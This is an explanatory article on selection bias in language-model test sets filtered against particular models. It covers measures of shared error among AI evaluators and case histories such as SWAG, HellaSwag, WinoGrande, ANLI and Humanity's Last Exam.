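# Selection bias when test items are filtered against the models being compared

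## Shared errors, and why the choice of test items matters

Selection bias in filtered test sets distorts comparisons between language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It arises when the builders of a test keep only the questions that a particular model answered wrongly, and someone then uses the test to compare that model, or a closely related one, with others. Builders have a sensible reason to filter, since a test on which every model scores near 100% cannot rank them, but this filter selects for one model's weaknesses. The bias affects accuracy rankings. It also affects, less visibly, measurements of whether AI checkers make the same mistakes as the models they check, which have become more important as AI systems take over the checking of other AI systems.

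Language models grade test answers, filter the text on which other models train, supply the reward signals that steer that training, and monitor systems in use (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). Human reviewers are slower and cost more. Any single evaluator may be wrong, so an obvious precaution is to ask one or more others and trust whatever they agree on.

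Whether the precaution works depends on how much the evaluators' errors overlap. Suppose three evaluators each judge 80% of a set of true-or-false claims correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same claims, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single evaluator. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which the majority vote of better-than-chance voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that they vote independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the independence condition on a panel of nine models and found the panel equivalent to about two independent votes.

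A blind spot is a kind of item on which a model errs systematically rather than by chance. Agreement between evaluators is reassuring only to the extent that they do not share blind spots, because where they do, the second evaluator approves the errors the first missed. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that models can agree because they share a bias, a memorised rule of thumb, or a habit of favouring the option in a certain position on the list.

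### One question, two evaluators

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly across repeated trials. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the replies of Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Both advise walking because 50 metres is a short distance.

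If those two were evaluators grading a third system that had told a user to walk, both would approve, and their agreement would be worthless because they share the same error. If both had insisted on driving, they would have agreed just as fully, but this would have been convergence, since each would have reached the correct answer. A supervisor who sees only that the verdicts match cannot tell convergence from shared error. To do that, the supervisor needs a probe item, which is a question with a known answer that shows how an evaluator judges and where it errs, and an answer key, which is the record of correct answers used to score the evaluator.

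Raw agreement is a poor sign of shared flaws because two good evaluators will agree on most things simply because they are mostly right, much as two good students hand in similar arithmetic homework without copying. Measuring shared error requires first removing the agreement that comes from both being right.

Even with an answer key, a single item shows what two evaluators answered but not why. Li and colleagues changed the car-wash question so that the person is going there to buy a gift card, which makes walking fine. A model that noticed where the car had to be in the original question will switch its answer, while one that has merely learned to treat driving as the safe reply will say "drive" again, although both answered the original correctly. Across 100 such pairs of scenarios, all ten models in the study sometimes applied a constraint that was no longer there, in 12% to 39% of trials,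 compared with 10% for human raters. Wrong answers also have different causes. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the model treated the car-wash question as a matter of distance in roughly 70% of failed trials, while in about 10% it acknowledged that the car had to be at the wash and still recommended walking. A "shared error" therefore means only that two evaluators were wrong on the same items, which may point to a common cause but does not establish one.

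### How to measure shared error

Researchers use several measures of shared error, and they do not all respond to the same thing. In an invented example, two evaluators, A and B, answer 100 four-option probe items. A misses 20 and B misses 30.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose A and B choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 12 items they both miss, and different wrong options on the other 3. They then give the same answer on 71 items, 62 correctly (convergence) and 9 incorrectly (shared error). A supervisor who looks only at their disagreements will not see those 9, which are nearly half of A's mistakes.

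The joint failure rate is the share of items that both evaluators get wrong, here 12%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the joint failure rate that independent errors would produce, in this case 20% of 30%, or 6%. The term after the plus sign is the extra overlap, which adds another 6 points. Gorbett and colleagues use the formula for true-or-false claims, where each p is the rate at which a model accepts false ones, but the algebra is the same for any record of right and wrong answers. The joint failure rate cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates, because every shared error counts towards both. In their example, two models with fixed error rates of 10% and 5% would fail together on 0.5% of claims if their errors were independent, and on as many as 5%, ten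 times more, if the weaker model also made every error the better one made.

For a larger panel, the joint failure rate is the share of items that every member fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that neither voting nor routing, in which a program picks one model for each question, can be right more often than one minus this rate, because when every member fails an item there is no correct answer to choose.

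Error correlation is the ρ in the formula above. Write each evaluator's results as a column of ones and zeros, one for an error and zero for a correct answer, and correlate the columns. Statisticians call the result for two such columns the phi coefficient, and some authors write φ for it. Turning the formula round gives

ρ = (joint failure rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

which for A and B is 0.06 / 0.183, or about 0.33. Zero means that the errors overlap no more than chance would have it, and a positive value means that the evaluators tend to fail together. The scale has a catch. It reaches 1 only when both evaluators have the same error rate. B makes more mistakes than A, so even if B had missed every item that A missed, their correlation would have stopped at 0.76. A difference in correlation between two pairs of models can thus reflect a difference in accuracy.

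Error consistency comes from research on vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether people and image-recognition networks stumble over the same pictures. Their measure is

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

"Observed" is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, 74% for A and B. "Expected" is the share their accuracies alone would give, (1−p₁)(1−p₂) + p₁p₂, or 62%. The result is 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32, which means that A and B matched on roughly a third of what was possible beyond chance. Expected agreement is subtracted because highly accurate evaluators match often even when they are independent. Two independent evaluators that are each 90% accurate will match on 82% of items, while two that are each 50% accurate will match on only half. A negative value means that each tends to succeed where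 the other fails, which a supervisor would want from a second opinion.

Under all three of these measures, two different wrong answers count as a joint failure like any other. For A and B that covers the 3 items on which both were wrong but disagreed, and where a supervisor would have had some warning. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, partly to repair this. CAPA keeps the form (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) and changes both ingredients. In its full version it uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. Where only a single answer from each model is available, the chosen option gets probability 1, and "observed" becomes the share of items on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong: 71% here. With m options per item, the expected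 share is

(1−p₁)(1−p₂) + p₁p₂ / (m−1).

Dividing by m−1 assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. (If items differ in their number of options, the formula uses the average of 1/(m−1) over the items.) For A and B, the expected share is 56% plus a third of 6%, or 58%, so CAPA is 0.13 / 0.42, or about 0.31. Zero again means that the models agree no more than two independent models with the same accuracies would. With two options, there is only one wrong answer to choose, so single-answer CAPA is identical to error consistency.

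*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared errors more directly, using only the items that both models got wrong. Agreement when both wrong is the share of these items on which the two models give the same wrong answer. For A and B, it is 9 out of 12, or 75%. If the items have four options and each model chooses at random among the three wrong ones, the expected agreement is a third.

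This simple measure does not show how often both models fail. A pair that failed together on only 4 items and chose the same wrong option on 3 of them would also score 75%. The chance level of one third is also usually too low, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If an item has one plausible wrong option and two absurd ones, models with no common history will tend to make the same error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and it was often an attractive one. Such a figure reflects both the models and the way the options were written. CAPA also assumes that wrong options are equally tempting, so it has the same weakness.

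The effective number of judges turns error correlation into something a buyer of evaluations can use. For k judges whose error correlation averages φ over all pairs,

effective number = k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

Kohli takes the formula from survey statistics, where it gives the number of independent respondents equivalent to a sample of similar people. A and B, with a correlation of 0.33, are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. If the average correlation φ stays the same, adding judges cannot raise this number above 1/φ, so at a correlation of 0.5, a panel of a thousand is equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

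All of these numbers depend on the test items as well as the evaluators. For example, two evaluators with no blind spot in common might judge 200 items, 100 easy and 100 hard. Neither ever errs on the easy items, and each errs half the time on the hard ones, independently of the other. Each then misses 50 items, and they miss about 25 together, twice what independence over the whole list would predict. Their error correlation is 0.33, the same as for A and B, and it comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard items. Kohli tried to allow for this by sorting items according to how much human annotators disagreed about them, and concluded that difficulty accounted for only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Even so, the same evaluators can show a different amount of shared error on a different list of items.

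### Where the items come from

Selection bias is the error that occurs when a case's chance of entering a sample depends on the variables being studied. Relationships in the sample can then differ from those in the population, even if every measurement is accurate.

*Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* explains the idea with the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have an ear infection and 100 have a throat infection. The two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. Everyone with either infection goes to the clinic and nobody else does, which makes 190 patients. In the town, 10% of people have a throat infection, whether or not they have an ear infection. At the clinic, 10 of the 100 patients with an ear infection also have a throat infection, while all 90 patients without an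 ear infection have one, because otherwise they would have stayed at home.

A doctor who judged the town only by the patients in the waiting room would conclude that ear infections protect people against throat infections, and that more than half the town had a throat infection. The doctor would be wrong even though every diagnosis was correct, and a bigger clinic that drew its patients in the same way would produce the same errors. Epidemiologists call a visit of this sort a collider, which *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* defines as a variable that two other variables influence. Looking only at people who share a value of a collider can create an association where none exists, or distort a real one.

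Many tests for language models are built by using models to filter the items. The builders start with a candidate pool, which contains all the items before any are removed. They give these items to one or more filtering models and remove those that the filtering models answer correctly. The remaining items form the filtered set. The compared models are the models or AI evaluators whose accuracy or shared errors the test is meant to measure. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls the filtering model the "adversary model".

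*ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, used a mild form of the procedure. Its builders generated 2,200 candidate questions, gave them to four filtering models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1), and kept those that at most two of the four answered correctly. That left 1,013 questions for people to review. All four models had missed 147 of these, three had missed 256 and two had missed 610. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a stricter rule. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, only questions that leading models answered incorrectly went on to two rounds of expert review.

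The models used to filter test items can be separate from the models being compared, but the two groups often overlap. For example, GPT-4.1 is in both groups when it is scored on the questions that survived the *ARCH-B* filter. A later model from the same company is a less clear case, because it may share some of GPT-4.1's blind spots but not others.

The car-wash question itself became famous because chat assistants got it wrong. It shows that several models can fail together on something easy, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do. Wu and colleagues selected the 1,145 items in their test in a similar way. They had a strong reasoning model attempt each candidate, accepted naturally worded items on which it failed, and rewrote those in which it had spotted the trap too easily. They state that the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common such failures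 are in everyday use. But they also compare their twelve models in pairs, by the items each one fails, to see which models fail alike.

Readers of such a comparison will want to apply its result beyond the filtered set, to the candidate pool or to the work that evaluators do in practice. Whether this is justified depends on what can be learned about a group of models from items selected using one of them.

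## The case for filtering: how items that defeat a model are collected

Most builders of filtered sets filter to address two problems with ordinary test sets, not to single out one model. Ordinary sets saturate, meaning that models' scores cluster near 100%, and some of the high scores come from accidental cues in the items rather than from the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Tests can saturate quickly. When GLUE, a collection of language tasks, appeared in 2018, its builders judged it beyond the methods of the day. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) notes that GLUE saturated within a year, and that models already ranked above people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. A saturated test ranks models unreliably. Suppose two models score 97% and 98% on 1,000 items. The luck of which items went into the test gives each score a standard error of about half a point, so the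 gap could well be due to chance. Both models answer at least 950 of the same items correctly, and those items don't help to tell the models apart.

Accidental cues are harder to see. Each of the more than half a million items in SNLI, a dataset from Stanford University, pairs two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Answering should require reading both. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, hid the first sentence from RoBERTa, a language model released by Facebook in 2019, and it still chose the right label 72% of the time, more than twice the rate of guessing. The model had learned the habits of the people who wrote the second sentences, such as using a negative word when they needed a contradiction.

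A researcher who searched for such cues by hand would find only the ones that came to mind. Le Bras and colleagues propose using a model to detect them, since a model that exploits a cue will do unusually well on the items containing it. Kiela and colleagues add a reason unrelated to cues. They care more about a system's worst performance than its average, because people may one day rely on it in critical settings, and a random sample of easy items reveals little about the worst case.

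The case for filtering is strong. If models earn many of their points through shortcuts, a test without those shortcuts measures their abilities more accurately, and a human check can ensure that the remaining items are still fair. But the argument assumes that models share the shortcuts, so that items chosen with one model are harder for all models to roughly the same degree. The builders' own results on this assumption are mixed.

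### Replacing the wrong answers: SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) asks models to predict what happens next in a video. Each of its 113,000 questions gives a caption and the start of the next one, followed by four possible endings. In one question, a woman on a stage takes a seat at a piano, and the right ending has her nervously putting her fingers on the keys. The right ending usually comes from the real caption. A language model wrote the wrong ones, which costs little and avoids the habits of human writers, but machine-written text has its own recognizable patterns. Zellers and colleagues therefore invented adversarial filtering to remove wrong endings that were easy to identify by those patterns.

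For each question, the language model generated 1,023 different endings, and the procedure began with nine of them. It randomly assigned 80% of the questions to a training set and 20% to a test set, trained a classifier on the training set to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and used it to score the endings in the test set. For each test question, the procedure replaced up to two machine-written endings that the classifier had rated less convincing than the real one with others from the pool that it had rated higher. It then drew a new random split, retrained the classifier from scratch, and repeated the process many times. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

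The classifier combined four simple models, which used features such as the length of an ending, how predictable its wording was, and which words it contained. The builders chose simple models because they thought these stylistic features should not reveal what happens next in a video. Crowd workers then saw the real ending alongside five machine-written ones. The builders kept a question if the workers ranked the real ending first or second, which happened about 74% of the time. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models at the time answered less than 60% correctly.

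This filter keeps each question and changes its wrong answers, whereas the filters described earlier remove whole questions. The effect is similar, because the wrong answers that remain are those the filtering model could not distinguish from the correct one.

BERT, a language model that Google released later in 2018, soon scored 86.7% on complete SWAG questions. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the endings, without the caption they were supposed to continue. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With the caption missing and the words shuffled, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions. BERT had learned to recognise the writing style of the model that produced the wrong endings, a style that the four simple filtering models had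 been too weak to detect.

HellaSwag replaced both models, using BERT-Large, a larger form of BERT, to filter and OpenAI's GPT to write the wrong endings. When BERT-Large filtered endings from SWAG's old writer, its accuracy never dropped below about 75%, however long the procedure ran, because all 1,023 candidates had the same telltale style. With GPT as the writer, its accuracy dropped below 30%. HellaSwag also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and found that two-sentence endings worked best because they were long enough for people to spot the nonsense but short enough for the models to miss it. Human checkers then removed machine-written endings that sounded realistic, which left 70,000 questions.

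People answered 95.6% of these correctly. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, GPT 41.7%, the smaller BERT-Base 40.5%, and an older system called ESIM+ELMo 33.3%. Guessing would give 25%. The builders were surprised that BERT-Large, the model used for filtering, still came first, and concluded that a dataset built to defeat BERT was also hard for every other model. This is good evidence for their case, because if filtering had captured only BERT-Large's peculiarities, models that played no part in it should have overtaken BERT-Large, and none did.

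It is weaker evidence that filtering leaves comparisons undisturbed. BERT-Large was already the strongest of these models, so it could lose part of its lead and still finish first, and there is no score on the same questions with unfiltered endings to show how large that lead should have been. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the choice of filtering model matters. Before the human checks, BERT-Large scored 63% on WikiHow questions filtered by BERT-Base and about 41% on those it had filtered itself. The builders took the 63% as a sign that a stronger model would not simply solve the test, which was fair at the time, but the difference of more than 20 points came from replacing BERT-Base with BERT-Large as the filter.

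Models have since nearly matched human accuracy on HellaSwag, as they did on SWAG. HellaSwag's builders had extrapolated from the models of 2019 and estimated that human-level accuracy would take about 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics card unless algorithms improved. OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Removing predictable items: AFLite

Adversarial filtering needs a model that can keep generating new wrong answers, and the filtering model has to be retrained in every round. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a method that takes less computation. It starts from finished items and deletes some of them.

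1. Fine-tune a language model on a small share of the items, then discard that share. Use the model to convert each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item inside the model.
2. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier, which can do little more than weigh the numbers and add them up, to predict the correct answers in the training part from the embeddings. Record its predictions for the held-out part. Do this many times with new splits.
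3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Take the items whose score reaches a threshold, and remove the most predictable of them, up to a maximum number called the slice.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when a round removes less than a full slice, or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

An invented example with six items shows the effect of the repetition. Each classifier trains on three items, each round has eight splits, the threshold is 0.75 and the slice is two items. Items A, B and C share a cue, a negative word that goes with the answer "contradiction". The splits happen to hold out every item equally often.

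| Item | Round 1: correct predictions | Score | Round 2: correct predictions | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | | | removed in round 1 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | | | removed in round 1 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | kept |
| D | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | removed in round 2 |
| E | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | kept |
| F | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | kept |

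In the first round, A, B and C all reach the threshold, but the slice holds only two items, so AFLite removes A and B. In the second round, C stays even though it contains the negative word, because the classifiers can no longer learn the cue from A and B and now find C hard to predict. AFLite removes D, which has become predictable among the remaining items, and then stops because one removal is less than a full slice. AFLite therefore deletes enough items containing a cue that the cue no longer helps the classifiers predict labels, but not necessarily all of them.

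This method tests whether a very simple classifier can predict the answer from the language model's embeddings, without using the model's own answer. The filtering model is therefore the one that supplies the embeddings, and the surviving items are those whose answers the classifier has difficulty predicting from them.

WinoGrande, the first test built this way, consists of short puzzles about what a word refers to. They imitate a classic set of puzzles. In one, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). Crowd workers wrote 77,000 items, of which 53,000 passed a check by three other people. The builders fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and ran AFLite on the other 47,000, with 64 classifiers per round, a training part of 10,000, a slice of 500 and a threshold of 0.75. AFLite kept 12,282 items.

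In one of the deleted pairs, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is weak in one sentence and strong in the other. A model can solve it by matching the negative word with the worse climber. In one of the pairs that survived, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other. Neither is described in good or bad terms, and the solver has to work out what the times imply. The best model of 2019 scored 79.1%, while people scored 94.0%.

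Le Bras and colleagues then tested AFLite more widely, starting with artificial data in which they knew where the cue was. They arranged points of two classes in concentric rings, a pattern that a linear classifier cannot learn, and gave 75% of the points extra numbers that revealed their class. On the most clearly separated rings, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7%, about chance, afterward. A more flexible classifier fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had removed the shortcut but kept the real pattern, which the flexible classifier could still learn. With language data, nobody knows in advance which patterns are shortcuts and which are real.

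They next applied AFLite to SNLI three times, with embeddings from three different models. The strictest filtering, with RoBERTa's embeddings, kept only 92,000 of 550,000 training items. They filtered the test items the same way. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, when trained and tested on each version. ESIM is an older system for comparing two sentences, and GloVe and ELMo are older methods of turning words into numbers.

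| | Full SNLI | Filtered with ESIM+GloVe | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The most striking result is the fall in RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. A smaller training set does not explain this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 items drawn at random. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed much of the help that sentence gave on its own. People's accuracy fell by only about 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may also delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

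As with HellaSwag, the models stay in the same order after filtering. RoBERTa comes first in every column, including the one for which it supplied the embeddings. But its lead over BERT is 1.3 points on full SNLI, 9.6 points when BERT is the filtering model, and 5.6 points when RoBERTa is. The choice of filtering model may not explain all of this variation, because the three filtered versions also differ in size and difficulty. Still, a reader who saw only one column would get a very different idea of RoBERTa's advantage depending on which column it was. Phang and colleagues later investigated this concern by retesting both AFLite and Adversarial NLI, another test from the same period.

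### Filtering what a model learns from

Some of the best evidence for AFLite concerns training rather than testing. Le Bras and colleagues also made a less heavily filtered version of SNLI, with 182,000 training items instead of 92,000. They trained RoBERTa on it and tested the model on items that other people had collected for other purposes. One of these tests, HANS, has three parts and contains sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. A model that treats shared words as proof gets these pairs wrong. The relevant baseline is RoBERTa trained on 182,000 SNLI items chosen at random.

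| Accuracy on HANS (%) | All 550,000 items | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different order | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Second sentence copied from a stretch of the first | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Second sentence a complete phrase from the first | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

The model learned more from the filtered items than from an equal number of random ones or from the full set, which was three times as large. Some of these scores varied widely between training runs, and the 38.5% varied by 15 points, but filtering gave higher scores on all three parts. On Adversarial NLI, training on the filtered items first and then on that test's own training data raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. The baseline there is the whole of SNLI, because Le Bras and colleagues did not report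 a random subset. On a set of items that require knowledge of the world, however, the random subset did better than the filtered one, with 56.4% against 53.9%.

These gains support the claim that AFLite removes misleading cues, but they don't show whether a test filtered with RoBERTa is equally fair to RoBERTa and its rivals. When researchers filter training data, they still measure the outcome on a separate test, so a badly chosen filter shows up as lower scores. Filtering the test changes the measurement itself, and there is no separate test to reveal the change. A method can therefore be excellent for choosing training data but doubtful for choosing the items used to compare models.

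### People writing against a live model: ANLI and Dynabench

AFLite can only remove items from a set that already exists. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items while a live model answers them. The best-known early example is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected in three rounds.

A paid writer received a short passage and one of SNLI's three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The model immediately returned a probability for each label. If it was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it was wrong, the writer explained the probable reason for the error, and two other people judged the item independently of the writer. When they disagreed, a third person decided, and items that still lacked support were dropped. Writers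 earned a bonus for each error that the checkers confirmed.

The filtering model changed from round to round. The first round used BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and a similar dataset called MNLI. The second used RoBERTa, trained on more data, including items from the first round. The builders trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and chose at random which one replied, so that writers could not learn the quirks of a single copy. The third round used another group of RoBERTa models, trained on the second round's items as well, and added passages from news, fiction, speech and other sources to those from Wikipedia. Fooling the model became harder after the first round, in which confirmed errors made up 18.3% of the items written, compared with 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third.

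ANLI's training set of about 163,000 items includes many that the model answered correctly, but its test set of 3,200 items contains only confirmed model errors. The filtering model's score on the test set was therefore zero by construction when the items were collected. The builders then trained three models on all the available data, including ANLI's training set. The third, XLNet, dates from about the same time as RoBERTa and was not used to collect items.

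| Accuracy (%) | SNLI, not filtered | Round 1, filtered by BERT | Round 2, filtered by RoBERTa | Round 3, filtered by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 91.8 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

The items are plainly difficult for all three models. When BERT had been trained only on SNLI and MNLI, with none of ANLI's data, it scored about 29% on each of the two rounds filtered against RoBERTa. Guessing would give 33%, so items written to fool RoBERTa had also fooled BERT. Kiela and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released the following year, did barely better than guessing on ANLI when it saw only a few examples. Weaknesses found in one model do carry over to others, as the case for filtering assumes.

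They do not carry over in full, however. RoBERTa leads XLNet on unfiltered SNLI, and by six points on the round filtered against BERT, but trails it by about two and four points on the two rounds filtered against RoBERTa. The pattern is stronger without ANLI's training data. BERT then scores zero on the first round and RoBERTa 47.6%, while BERT is ahead on the other two. Nie and colleagues took the reversal as evidence that the three models have different weaknesses. It is equally evidence about the test, because which model looks best depends on which one the writers were trying to fool.

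Nie and colleagues also compared two training sets of the same size, one of only SNLI and MNLI items and one in which ANLI items replaced half of these. Training on the mixed set raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI's first round from 45.1% to 72.6% and hardly affected its scores on SNLI and MNLI.

ANLI's builders said they could always collect another round if the test saturated. Dynabench, a web platform that Kiela and colleagues opened with four tasks, made this a continuing process. Writers try to fool the current best models, other people check the items that succeed, and those items are used to train stronger models, which become the next targets. The platform also measures how often people fool a model when they are free to try anything, which a fixed test cannot do. That rate should fall as models improve, provided that the writers stay equally good.

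For a fourth round of ANLI, the platform's builders put two models of different architectures in the loop, partly to avoid a dataset "too closely aligned to a particular target model or architecture" (Kiela and colleagues). For other tasks, they varied the writing rather than the model. When writers had to fool a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative, they produced more varied sentences by editing a real review than by starting from scratch. A year later, *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) let anyone set up a new task of this kind by writing a short configuration file.

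All of these results involve models from 2018 to 2020, which today's systems surpassed years ago, so the results don't show what AI can do now. They are still useful because the builders tested several models on items filtered by known models, and newer projects seldom publish anything as complete.

### The practice today

Test builders still filter for the same reasons, but now use stronger models and more expensive writers. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the widely used exam-style test MMLU, dropped questions that most models in a group could answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* after leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. They invited specialists to submit questions, offering $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Before anyone could submit a question, a panel of models had to attempt it.

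The panel consisted of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. A question that called for a written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers cut these to the final 2,500. Experts have since disputed some of the answers.

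Phan and colleagues say that the low scores on the finished test are partly by design. When they ran the panel models again in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These scores are above zero because a model can answer differently on a second attempt, and the builders chose to keep questions where this happened. Among models outside the panel, Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were tested only on the questions without images, scored 8.5% and 13.4%. Grok 2's result fits the builders' view, since it was not used in the filtering and still scored within the panel's range. o3-mini may have scored highest because the questions were not filtered against it, or because it was newer and better than the panel models. Separating the two explanations would require scores on the rejected questions.

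*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser rule, used in the spring of 2026 to collect research-level mathematics questions. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote 100 questions, most of them during a three-day workshop. Five models attempted each question: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a version of Grok. The platform accepted a question only if at most three of them solved it. The guidelines also ruled out superficial traps, such as a variable named π that a model might take for the number, to try to exclude failures caused by misreading a question rather than by weak mathematics.

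The rule would have allowed the five models 300 correct answers in total, but they gave only 88. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions, and the others solved between 6 and 15 each. One reason the total was so low is that many contributors read the models' replies and kept revising questions that had already passed. The five models therefore shaped the collection more than the written rule implies, and the same may be true wherever writers can see a model's answers as they work.

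The collection also shows how quickly a hard test can become easy. In September 2026, Stump and colleagues tried newer models, this time with web search and code execution. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91 of the 100 questions, and all but one have now been solved by some model at least once. Some of the improvement may come from the questions having been public since June. Even so, people building a test to distinguish the best models have good reason to keep discarding questions those models can solve.

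GPT-5.5 failed 56 of the 100 questions in the single attempt made during collection. When it later had 20 attempts at each question, it solved 75 at least once, so it could sometimes solve at least 31 of the 56 it had failed. A filter that relies on one attempt therefore collects questions the model missed by chance along with those it consistently fails, and only the latter will remain hard for it when someone runs the test again.

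## The case against: tests that single out the filtering model

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree with the builders of filtered sets that scores on ordinary tests had saturated while top systems still failed simple checks of the skills those tests were supposed to cover. But they disagree about the remedy, because in their view collecting a current model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a test useful.

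Bowman and Dahl hold that a clear win on a test should be strong evidence that the winner is better at the task. Filtering weakens this evidence because a model can then score well either by making fewer errors than the filtering model or by making different ones. The items that would expose those different errors are ones the filtering model answered correctly, so the test's builders have removed them. Bowman and Dahl worry that this encourages researchers to develop models that are "different without being better". For example, a team could avoid the text on which the filtering model was trained so that its own model makes different mistakes.

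### Different errors instead of fewer

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidate items, models A and B each answer 800 correctly, and model C answers 700. A and B share 100 errors, A and C share 60, and B and C share 120. The table shows how the models score on the whole pool and on the 200 items that remain if the builders keep only A's failures, or only B's.

| | Whole pool | A's failures only | B's failures only |
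|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 40% |

A and B are equally accurate, but each scores 50 points lower than the other on its own failures. C makes 50% more errors than B yet scores highest on A's failures, because 240 of its 300 errors are on items that A answered correctly, which the test excludes. In general, a model's error rate on A's failures is its joint failure rate with A divided by A's error rate, so its other errors don't affect its score. For B, the error rate is 10% / 20%, or 50%.

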